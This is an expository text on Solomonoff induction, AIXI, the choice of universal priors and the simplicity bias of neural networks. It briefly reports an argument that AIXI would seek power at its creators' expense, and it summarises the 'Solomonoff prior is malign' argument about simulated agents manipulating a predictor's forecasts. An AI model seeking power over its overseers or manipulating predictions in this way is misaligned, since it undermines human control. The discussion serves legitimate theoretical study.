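Solomonoff's 1978 theorem limits the expected total error of the universal forecasts. Suppose a computable rule, which may involve chance, generates the data, and its shortest program has b bits. If the difference between the universal forecast and the true probability is squared at every step, the expected sum of these squares over all time is at most b × ln √2, or about 0.35 × b. For a rule of 100 bits, that is about 35. An infinite series of squares can have a finite sum only if the squares shrink towards zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Exceptions are possible, such as a fair coin that never lands tails, but their total probability is zero.

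If the rule involves no chance, we can also limit the number of mistakes. Suppose Omar always bets on the symbol he considers more likely. Each time he is wrong, he has given the correct symbol a probability of at most 50%, so he loses at least 1 bit. His total loss on the alternating sequence is at most 10 bits, so he will make at most 10 mistakes on it, however long it runs.

Convergence requires the source to be computable, a much weaker condition than most statistical guarantees require. The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation needed independent examples from a fixed source, but here the data may drift, or each symbol may depend on the entire past, as long as some program describes how. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish's quip that nature, as far as he knows, does not share statisticians' limits on computation. If nature isn't computable, the convergence theorem may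 not apply, but the regret bound still does, because it compares the universal predictor only with other predictors. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is a number that no program can calculate. A computable predictor can still learn that chance from the tosses, and the universal predictor does nearly as well.

Solomonoff also notes that the total error in conventional statistics grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the total error of his method stays below a fixed limit. For example, if a coin always lands heads, Ruth's predictor has a total loss of log₂(n + 1) after n heads, which is about 10 bits after a thousand heads and 20 after a million. She spread her prior smoothly over all possible chances of heads, so the exact hypothesis "always heads" has zero weight. A universal prior gives that hypothesis substantial weight because a very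 short program can describe it. The comparison somewhat favors the universal prior, since Solomonoff's limit assumes that the true rule has a finite description, while the usual statistical models allow parameters with infinitely many digits.

A limit on the total error doesn't determine when the errors will occur. For example, the source might print a million 1s and then change. Rathmanner and Hutter calculate that after n 1s in a row, the universal forecast gives a 0 a probability of 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because "stop at a million" is a shorter instruction. Both probabilities are tiny, and the difference is somewhat reasonable, since real processes do tend to change at round numbers. But it means forecasts don't improve steadily with every observation.

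### When data are few

The alternating rule takes only 10 bits because it is about as simple as a rule can be. Suppose the rule linking a patient's symptoms to a disease takes 5,000 bits and a hospital has 300 past patients. Forecasting 50% for every patient loses only 300 bits, so a guarantee of losing at most 5,000 bits more than the best rule is worthless. If a doctor already knows all but 20 bits of the rule, 300 patients are plenty. In general, the regret bound is uninformative until there are more yes-or-no observations than bits in the rule. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats the convergence theorem as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

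Earlier data can lower the limit on a predictor's future error. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that sends the same detailed image over and over, where the image takes about a million bits to describe. At the start, the limit on total error is about 690,000. Once the predictor has received the image a single time, the limit on all future error drops to a small constant, because the rule is now just "copy what came before". This limit depends on the conditional complexity K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program for the source μ when the program can read the past data x. It also depends on the number of observations so far, but that term is usually small. K(μ|x) is small if the future resembles the past, but it may be nearly as large as the original complexity if the source later does something quite unlike its past.

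Solomonoff recommended including data with no direct connection to the problem, because more data makes his forecasts depend less on the reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues go further and let the programs consult a store of everything the learner already has, such as a snapshot of the web. A program that fetches and runs a large piece of existing software can then be very short. They prove that, apart from a small constant, a rival's advantage over this version of the universal predictor can't exceed the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the store lacks. A specialised method full of published medical knowledge would have a large advantage over the original predictor but hardly any over this one.

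### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action with AIXI, an idealised agent. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number it tries to accumulate. An environment ν is now a program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI follows the policy π, a complete plan for how to act after any history, that maximises

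Σ 2^−K(ν) × V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect in environment ν. After each observation, the agent updates the weights of the environments by Bayes' rule.

AIXI is an ideal of a general agent because its formula contains nothing specific to any task. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as "nearly parameter-free". The universal prior helps AIXI predict what will happen, but it doesn't help people specify the reward, which they would still have to supply. The same paper repeats an argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose.

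AIXI is even further from computable than Solomonoff's predictor, but researchers still use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the theory around it "today's best understanding of machine (super) intelligence in the limit" and cites recent work in which the predictor handles most of what AIXI does. On that view, training a large model to predict internet text is a rough approximation of universal prediction, and developers can get a general agent by adding planning and search. This fits how developers build many current agents, though the theory doesn't show how close the approximation is.

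The guarantees also weaken when a system must act, because an agent gets evidence only about the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecast. Suppose an agent's prior gives a heavy weight to worlds in which opening a certain door permanently ends all reward. The agent will leave the door shut, so it will never collect the evidence that would lower that weight. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews proofs that a badly chosen universal prior can permanently prevent this. One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Eventually it will pick a world in which the door is safe, and will open it.

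## Whether a universal prior is free of human choices

Much of the appeal of a universal prior is that people can apply it to a problem they know nothing about. By the Church-Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any procedure that we can describe precisely, so Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the computable explanations cover "essentially any conceivable natural environment". That settles the hypothesis class, but the prior also needs weights, which come from program lengths on a reference machine that somebody has to choose. Critics object to this choice and add that nobody can run the resulting predictor. Supporters answer both objections, but their two answers conflict.

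### Simplicity depends on the language

Any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions if the language is chosen to suit it. Coding theory lets us give each explanation with prior probability p a code word of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up, so that no code word is the start of another. Explanations that someone already considers likely then have short descriptions. For example, four explanations with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 could have the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111.

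Suppose Viktor is fond of the odd cubic from the 19-point puzzle. He designs a computer on which the program 0 computes the cubic, and a 1 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. His computer is universal because it can still run every ordinary program. If the shortest program that returns its input is 10 bits long on an ordinary machine, it is 11 bits long on Viktor's, where the program for the cubic is 1 bit long. After the three observations, he favours the cubic by 1,024 to 1 and is almost certain that the function's value at 0 is 9.

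Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same point with a row of ten 0s. In Python, printing 0s forever takes less code than printing ten 0s and then 1s forever, but the reverse is true on what he calls a "gruesome" machine. The name comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1955 defined "grue" to mean green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, and "green" is the simpler word only for people whose language already contains it.

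The standard reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering given enough data. Any universal machine can run another's programs with the help of an interpreter, so the lengths of the shortest programs for a string on two machines differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. In Viktor's case, the extra symbol at the front of each ordinary program adds 1 bit, so his total log loss over any sequence is at most 1 bit more than it would be with the ordinary machine. If the function does return its input, he gets the fourth point badly wrong, but he did unusually well on the first three, and from then on his forecasts match everyone else's. More generally, the forecasts of any two universal priors converge with probability one.

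This is correct but helps little when data are limited. Sterkenburg points out that the constant stays fixed only if we choose both machines first and then let the sequence grow. If we start from a particular sequence, we can find a machine that makes the difference as large as we like. The constant can also be large for machines that nobody picked to make it so. For example, an interpreter of 5,000 bits would make the guarantee useless to the previous section's hospital with 300 patients.

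### A machine that stops an agent exploring

For a predictor, the constant at least limits the damage. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI, the ideal agent described in the previous section, has no such protection. They start with any computable policy π, however silly, and a small number ε. They then define a punishing world that behaves just like the ordinary universal mixture of worlds, ξ, for as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent does anything else, it receives no reward ever again. The new prior is

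ξ′ = ½ × (punishing world) + (ε/2) × ξ

Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior. It is still universal, since every computable world keeps some weight. If ε is 0.01, the punishing world starts with about 99% of the weight. The agent can't lower this weight by following π, because the two parts of the mixture make identical predictions until it deviates. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected reward from deviating is less than 0.01. Like the agent in the previous section that left its door shut, AIXI will therefore follow π as long as the expected reward from following it is more than 0.01.

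In a prediction game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct symbol, π might be a policy that gets every third symbol right. AIXI would then get only a third of the symbols right, worse than tossing a coin. It would do well again if it maximized only the next reward, because threats about later rewards would no longer affect its choices. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof by pairing every possible world with a punishing copy of itself.

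The bad machine is close to a good one. With ε at 0.01, programs for the good machine need only about 7 extra bits to run on the bad one. A predictor using the bad machine would lose at most about 7 more bits over its lifetime, but an agent using it could lose nearly all the available reward.

The choice of machine also affects measurements of an agent's intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring agents by their expected reward across all computable worlds, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the test uses the same machine as the agent. With a different machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

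These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should consider them unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable ranking exists. We could instead accept only machines with a short interpreter on some trusted machine, but then we have to choose the trusted machine. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore designed such an agent, whose average performance approaches the best possible on any universal machine. However, it has to try actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

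### Putnam's diagonal argument

The second, older complaint dates from 1963, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

The proof constructs, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence that it predicts badly. The sequence starts with 0. Each later symbol is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. A program can follow this rule, so the sequence is computable. The predictor never gives more than 50% to any symbol after the first, so it loses at least 1 bit on each of them, while a predictor that runs the program loses nothing.

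One example is Ruth's predictor from the previous section, which treats the symbols as independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After the opening 0, it gives a 1 a probability of 1/3, so we write a 1. That brings the probability back to 1/2, so we write a 0, and so on. The result is 010101..., the sequence on which Ruth lost 1,005 bits in 1,000 symbols. The same recipe gives an endless row of 0s for a predictor that always forecasts 50%.

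Ruth could add the alternating rule to her predictor, but the enlarged predictor is still computable, so the recipe produces another sequence that defeats it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the rival needs only about as much computing time as the predictor it beats. Adding many such rivals to the mixture drastically increases its computing time, and the next rival can still beat it.

Solomonoff's predictor escapes the argument only because it isn't computable. Its supporters reply that a computer can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer. This works quite well for the prior M(x), since each program found to print x adds to the total and nothing reduces it. But a forecast is a ratio of such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall as more programs are run. Sterkenburg proves that forecasts can't be approximated from one side, as the prior can. The estimates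 converge on the right value, but the next one may be further from it than the last.

Someone therefore has to decide when to stop calculating and issue a forecast. If a program makes that decision, the calculation and the stopping rule together are a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, we can't build the predictor.

### Occam's razor and Neth's dilemma

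Another reason Sterkenburg doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor is that the link with short programs depends on how we describe the prior. Suppose we generate programs by flipping a biased coin that gives a 1 on 90% of flips and a 0 on the rest. A program of twenty 1s then has a probability of 12%, while one of five 0s has a probability of 0.001%, so the longer program has far more weight. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields the same set of priors as a fair one.

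Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method already approximates it. For any method, we can design a universal machine that runs nothing else within a given time limit, and the method then approximates that machine's prior. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's theory therefore rules nothing out until we specify a machine. Nobody would choose a machine designed this way in practice, and the advice does have some content if we use an ordinary programming language. But Sterkenburg argues that this content comes from the language, so an argument for one machine over another is an argument for a particular inductive bias.

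Neth argues that the two standard replies to critics of universal priors undermine each other. Supporters answer objections to the choice of reference machine by saying that all universal priors converge, and objections that the prior can't be computed by saying that we can approximate it. By Putnam's argument, however, each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may rule out different sequences. The convergence theorem requires the two predictors to assign probability zero to the same events, so it may not apply to the approximations.

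Ines and Ruth both have computable predictors, but more data pushes Ines further away from Ruth. Ines gave the alternating rule a prior of one half, while Ruth's prior gives zero probability to the sequence alternating forever. After twenty alternating symbols, Ines is practically certain that the pattern will never stop, and Ruth is still certain that it will. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart on this kind of polarisation. If one person's prior allows something that another's rules out, the first must give some probability to their ending up in maximal disagreement, even though they see the same evidence.

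We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. They would then have to converge, but they would also exclude some computable patterns in advance, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid. Neth also considers the reply that a supporter's real prior is Solomonoff's and the approximations are only tools for calculating. He doubts that a physical person or machine could have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense.

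His argument refutes the claim that the theory gives everyone the same objective starting point. It is less of a problem for builders, because they can average any predictors they know about. Mixing Ines's predictor with Ruth's would settle their disagreement as easily as mixing it with Omar's did, but it would not help with patterns that neither of them has thought of.

### Accessibility from an information vantage point

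In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues conceded the point about language outright. They call simplicity "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have" and propose to replace it with accessibility. A method is accessible to a learner if the learner can find it from a short string. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long when written out in full and somewhat shorter when compressed. A computer with an internet connection can use a one-line download command instead, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. A learner's information vantage point is everything it already has to hand, including its files, software and network access.

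To make this exact, they give the reference machine a second input, called an oracle, containing the store of existing information mentioned in the previous section. Coin tosses still determine the programs, but a program can now look things up in the store. The choice of machine then matters much less, because if we have a better language, its interpreter is already in the store and a program needs only the address. Viktor's cubic is a short program for him because he has a copy of it, but a long one for anyone who doesn't.

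We can now write the previous section's limit on a rival's advantage as a formula. If M^q(x) is the probability that the predictor gives the data x when its store is q, and M^{p,q}(x) is the probability when we add the rival's code p to the store, then

extra loss ≤ log₂( M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x) ) + a constant

The logarithm is the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data, given the store. Suppose the data have a probability of 2^−300 given the store alone and 2^−280 when the rival's code is added. The code then contains 20 bits of information about the data that the store lacked, and the rival's advantage is at most about 20 bits.

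The older regret bound used the length of the rival's program, which can be a poor guide. For example, a rival that combines a simple method with an endless list of random numbers has an infinitely long program, so the older bound places no limit on its advantage. The new bound stays small because the random numbers contain hardly any information about the data.

Ebtekar and colleagues don't claim that this removes the human contribution. An engineer decides what the system can reach, and so sets its vantage point. She can give it all the information she has, but they prove that she can't create information she lacks. On average, the output of a program of r bits contains at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what is in the store, even if the program uses random numbers. The output also can't contain more of this information than the program itself did. A bigger store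 doesn't always help. A library of every possible book would be useless, because the directions to any particular book would be about as long as the book.

Some of what engineers supply saves computation without adding new information. With unlimited computing time, a learner with only the knowledge of 1960 could work out much of modern machine learning, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that perhaps "even Plato could have discovered the transformer". Computation alone would not have given Plato the readings of modern telescopes or the unpredictable course of art and politics since his time.

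The theorem guarantees only that no accessible rival will do much better, so all of them may still do badly. The predictor remains uncomputable, so anyone who gives this reply accepts one side of Neth's dilemma. The theorem is also about prediction, and its bound doesn't protect an agent from a dogmatic prior, because the gap of about 7 bits between Leike and Hutter's bad machine and a good one could easily fall within the constant. Still, accessibility is a more useful way to think about the builder's role than simplicity, because people can inspect what a system has access to and add what is missing, whereas they can argue indefinitely about which language is natural.

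### Limits on computing time

With unlimited computing, a short program that runs for a trillion years counts as much as an equally short one that finishes in a second. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which reduces the weight of slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied his version and a variant of their own:

S(x) = Σ 2^−length(p) / time(p, x)

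Here time(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time lowers a program's weight as much as one extra bit of length. A 10-bit program that takes about a million steps has the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes about a thousand. In Schmidhuber's version, length counts roughly twice as heavily, so the shorter program would have about 1,000 times the weight of the longer one. Somebody has to choose how much time counts relative to length, as well as which reference machine to use.

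Filan and colleagues proved that their variant of the speed prior predicts well whenever the time needed to compute the source grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. If such a source involves no chance, the number of mistakes grows no faster than the logarithm of the length, whereas Solomonoff's predictor makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence. Speed priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's prior, but Filan and colleagues' method for computing their variant takes doubly exponential time. If the time grows like 2^(2^n), ten symbols take a number of steps that is 309 digits long.

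Putnam's argument explains why neither prior can be easy to compute. If one were, the sequence in which every term is the opposite of what that prior predicts would be easy to compute too. The predictor would then have to make few mistakes on that sequence, but by construction all its predictions are wrong. Any predictor that can learn every sequence of a given difficulty must therefore be harder to compute than those sequences.

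A limit on computing also changes what there is to learn. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider pseudorandom number generators, short programs whose output looks like coin tosses. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity, so an unlimited learner would find it simple, but a practical learner without the secret starting number can do no better than guess. A limit on computing can also give a learner more to learn. In the Game of Life, a few fixed rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and an unlimited learner could just run them. A learner without the time for that can do better by learning about the shapes that emerge and travel across the grid, even though the rules don't include those shapes.

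Finzi and colleagues therefore divide the information in data into what looks random to a learner with a given computing budget and the structure that learner can extract, which they call epiplexity. Formally, epiplexity is the information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within the budget. A rough estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. This area is small for pictures with shuffled pixels, because the loss starts high and stays there, and for simple repetitive code, because there is little to learn. It is larger for working algorithms and photographs of animals, which contain structure that takes longer to learn.

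By this measure, computing can create useful information. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess from short rules and a short training algorithm, without any human games. Its large network contains almost no information beyond those when measured by Kolmogorov complexity, but it contains a great deal for any learner that can't repeat the training. The order of the data matters too. Language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, though the total information is the same. Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity tracks how well models transfer to other tasks, but they caution that it measures how much structure a model has absorbed, not whether a particular task will need it. Builders' choices of computing budget and data order, like their choice of reference machine, therefore affect what a learner treats as a pattern.

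### Agents inside short programs

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a stranger objection. He argued that a short program could simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, and that these beings might realise that someone elsewhere makes decisions with a universal prior. They could then make part of their universe reproduce that person's data exactly, so that the program gains weight as an explanation, and change the output when an important forecast came up. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument with further examples. The argument works only if specifying the simulated universe and the right part of it takes about as few bits as the best ordinary explanation. Sceptics reply that picking the target from a vast number of possible ones requires extra bits. Defenders answer that an ordinary explanation also needs bits to locate the observer in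 our universe. The regret bound offers some protection, because programs lose weight whenever they forecast wrongly, but a single wrong forecast could be enough if the stakes were high. For real systems, the most convincing reply is that simulating a universe takes an enormous number of steps, so a speed prior would give such programs very little weight, and no predictor that anyone can build could run them.

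## Measurements of the built-in preferences of neural networks

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, but we can measure the prior of a small neural network directly. Training starts from random weights, and each setting of the weights determines a function that the network computes. If we draw random weights many times and count how often each function comes up, the counts estimate the prior that the network's design gives it.

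### Drawing weights at random

The standard test case is a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so we can write any function as a row of 128 zeros and ones, one output for each combination. This makes 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, including "always output 0" and "output 1 if most of the inputs are 1". If random weights were equally likely to produce each function, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

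Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, made these draws for a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Some functions came up repeatedly. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If it holds for the whole list, probabilities vary by about 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can't measure a probability far below one in ten billion.

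The common functions were simple ones. The researchers scored each row of 128 digits by its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as we read along the row. File compressors use the same idea. A row of zeros gets a very low score and a row of coin tosses a high one. The probability of a function f with score K(f) stayed below a limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

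where a and b are constants for the network. This looks a lot like the universal prior. Lempel-Ziv complexity is a crude substitute for program length, since it misses most of the regularities that a program could exploit, but other measures gave similar results, including the size of the shortest logical formula for the function. After training, the networks generalised worse the more complex the target function was.

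Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded that this bias towards simple functions is the main reason neural networks generalise. But their evidence was only a correlation. Nobody could change the bias much in these networks, so some other property might have explained the generalisation.

### Weakening the preference for simplicity

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a network's built-in preference for simple functions. They replaced the ReLUs in a ten-layer network with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, and drew the weights from a bell curve whose width they could set. When the curve's width was 1, the network's prior resembled that of a ReLU network. When it was 8, the network was in what physicists call a chaotic regime, and its preference for simple functions was weaker. The same increase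 in width hardly affected the bias of a ReLU network.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of these at random got half the test inputs wrong, as the counting theorem implies. The strongly biased networks did much better than the weakly biased ones on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones.

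The weaker bias was still very strong, so it's a little surprising that it did so much harm. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the width-8 network made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each one shrinks as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it shrinks only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together 1,024 times as likely as those of complexity 20. So a slightly weaker preference for simplicity makes the network far more likely to produce a complex function than a simple one, and the researchers found that training couldn't overcome this.

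Changing the starting weights also changes how training proceeds, which might have explained the result instead. To check this, the researchers used Bayes' rule to predict which functions training would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples and an error of 10%, that probability is about 1 in 850. The researchers multiplied this likelihood by the measured prior at each level of complexity, and the predictions matched the main trends in thousands of trained networks, for both widths. The prior therefore accounts for most of the difference, at least in networks this small.

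In a further test, they discarded every function above a set level of complexity, which adds a hard constraint to the network's soft preference. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As they raised the limit further, the unbiased learner's error climbed steadily, while the strongly biased network's error barely changed. Builders rarely know how complex their target is, so it helps that the strongly biased network works about as well without a limit.

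Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. More widely spread starting weights made the networks more biased towards complex functions and worse at classifying new pictures. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter or half of the training digits, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of networks strongly biased towards simple functions shrank. The researchers couldn't calculate the likelihoods for networks of this size, so the evidence here rests on an analogy with the small case.

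### Simplicity in real data

A preference for simple functions is useful only if the functions people want to learn are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that these functions are usually simple, whatever the field, and that neural networks also favor simple functions. If so, a single learner could serve many fields with little tailoring.

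Compression provides evidence that real data has structure. Researchers used an ordinary file compressor to reduce a large set of product reviews to 393 megabytes, but it reduced the set only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled the contents. They also compressed labels, using trained classifiers. A list of 100,000 yes-or-no labels takes 100,000 bits. If a classifier gives every correct label a probability of 90%, encoding the labels takes only about 15,200 bits for someone who has the classifier. The full description must also include the classifier and the decoding program, but it is still shorter than the list if these take fewer than 84,800 bits together. The researchers were able to compress the labels of most of the datasets they tried this way. They also proved that if labels are random, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough dataset.

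Next they gave convolutional networks, which are designed for images, tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. Each column of the table became one pixel. Neighbouring pixels in these "pictures" have nothing to do with each other, so the network's main assumption about images was wrong, yet it still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues explain this with a guarantee like the one for empirical risk minimisation, in which the length of the compressed network replaces the logarithm of the number of hypotheses:

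error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length in bits, n is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. A network that compresses to 8,000 bits and is trained on 100,000 examples will, with 95% confidence, have an error at most 17 percentage points above its training error. For the tables, the guaranteed maximum error was close to the actual test error. These results show that short solutions exist and that training can find them. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training favors such solutions, because the researchers made their networks compressible by letting only 250 to 2,000 numbers vary during training.

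One test of language models used number sequences generated from small formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i counts up from 0. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions preferred simple sequences more strongly. But simple sequences presumably also appear more often in the text that GPT-3 learned from, so this test can't distinguish a general preference for simplicity from familiarity with those sequences.

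To find out which preferences GPT-2, an older language model, has before training, researchers generated 100,000 binary sequences of length 100 from each of several versions of the model, using both random and trained weights. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
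| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 with random weights, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that even untrained language models prefer simple sequences. With so many samples, the difference in complexity from coin tosses is certainly not chance, but it is less than 0.4%, while training lowered complexity by 38% to 53%. The measure may understate the untrained bias because it detects only exact repetition, so 99 zeros followed by a 1 would get the maximum complexity score of 100. Still, on these figures, nearly all of a language model's preference for simple sequences comes from its training text.

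The researchers also tested whether one learner can suit both small and large datasets. GoogLeNet, a small image network, reached 93.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 69.8% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A vision transformer reached 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet. The researchers averaged the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, and the combination reached 93.9% and 81.1%. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10, it scored 3 points lower than GoogLeNet alone. A soft preference for the simpler network therefore largely replaced the need for an engineer to choose between the two.

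### Architecture or optimiser

The random draws suggest that simplicity comes from the architecture, but optimisers have biases too. One way to separate the two influences is to remove the optimiser. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called guess and check, which draws all the weights of an image network at random, checks whether the network labels every training picture correctly, and draws again if it doesn't. A network that guessed at random between two classes would label 16 pictures correctly about once in 65,536 tries, and 32 pictures about once in 4.3 billion, so the method works with a few dozen pictures at most.

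Chiang and colleagues showed that their network, which had more than 10,000 weights, could label every training picture correctly and all 10,000 test pictures wrongly, so fitting the training pictures did not force it to generalise. Yet randomly drawn networks that fit the training pictures did about as well on new pictures as networks trained by gradient descent. The researchers proposed that weight settings that generalise well take up much more of the available space than settings that don't. However, they compared only networks with similar training losses, and acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without this matching.

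Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had also put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues started it from weights drawn from the range −1 to 1, which is unusually wide. This made the network's outputs so large that once it labelled the training pictures correctly, the loss was tiny and training practically stopped. After training on 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7, the results on new pictures were as follows.

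| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, wide starting weights | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so the architecture alone accounts for some 33 points of improvement, and a properly started optimiser for another 13 or 14. The architecture has the larger influence, but the optimiser still removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors. This fits Das and colleagues' results on starting weights.

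Peleg and Hein found that widening the layers helped gradient descent but did little for random networks, so they attribute the benefit to the optimiser. Adding layers hurt both about equally, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. In 2025, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* gave proofs for matrix factorisation, a simplified model that replaces the network with a product of matrices. In this model, guess and check gets worse with width, eventually becoming provably inferior to gradient descent, but gets better with depth. The results on depth conflict, though Peleg and Hein don't claim that extra layers always hurt.

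*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a good explanation of why random networks generalise at all. It starts from the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, and each of its 101,000 weights takes one of 16 values, including zero. Suppose 10 hidden units are enough to compute the true function. We can copy those 10 units into the large network and set the outgoing weights of the other 990 to zero. This fixes 2,000 weights. The other 99,000 can take any of the 16 values, because they lead only to units that no longer affect the output.

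At least 16^−2,000 of all weight settings therefore compute the true function, whereas about 16^−101,000 would compute a function that needed every weight to be exactly right. Both fractions are tiny, but the number of examples needed depends on their logarithms. By the paper's theorem, a random network that fits about 56,000 examples has an error below 10%, with 95% confidence. If all 101,000 weights mattered, the same formula would require 2.8 million examples. Functions that constrain fewer weights get a larger share of the settings, much as short programs get more probability in the universal prior.

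The theorem assumes that a narrow network labels everything correctly. For it to explain the 25% error of ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, there would have to be a perfect network with a twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 parameters. Buzaglo and colleagues can't check whether one exists. Their results for deep networks also require weights that take a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed that restriction for ReLU networks of any depth. In their guarantee, the error shrinks in proportion to

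w × d × W × D / n

up to logarithmic factors, where w and d are the width and depth of the smallest network that explains the data, W and D are those of the network in use, and n is the number of examples. Doubling W roughly quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the examples needed. They also proved a version in which an adversary corrupts some of the labels and the network has to fit those too. The guarantee gets worse as the number of bad labels grows, but the network can still be right nearly everywhere else.

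In an earlier paper, from 2024, Teney and colleagues reported that the bias of untrained networks towards simple functions depends on components such as ReLUs, and that other components can produce a preference for complex functions. The tanh experiment is consistent with this. Designers seem to have settled on components that favour simple functions, probably because networks made from them worked.

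### Language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction

Some researchers go further and describe large language models as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock hypothesize that transformers approximate it better than any other existing method. In this analogy, weights correspond to programs, and choosing weights at random corresponds to writing a program by coin tosses. Mingard and colleagues are more cautious and say only that there may be fruitful links.

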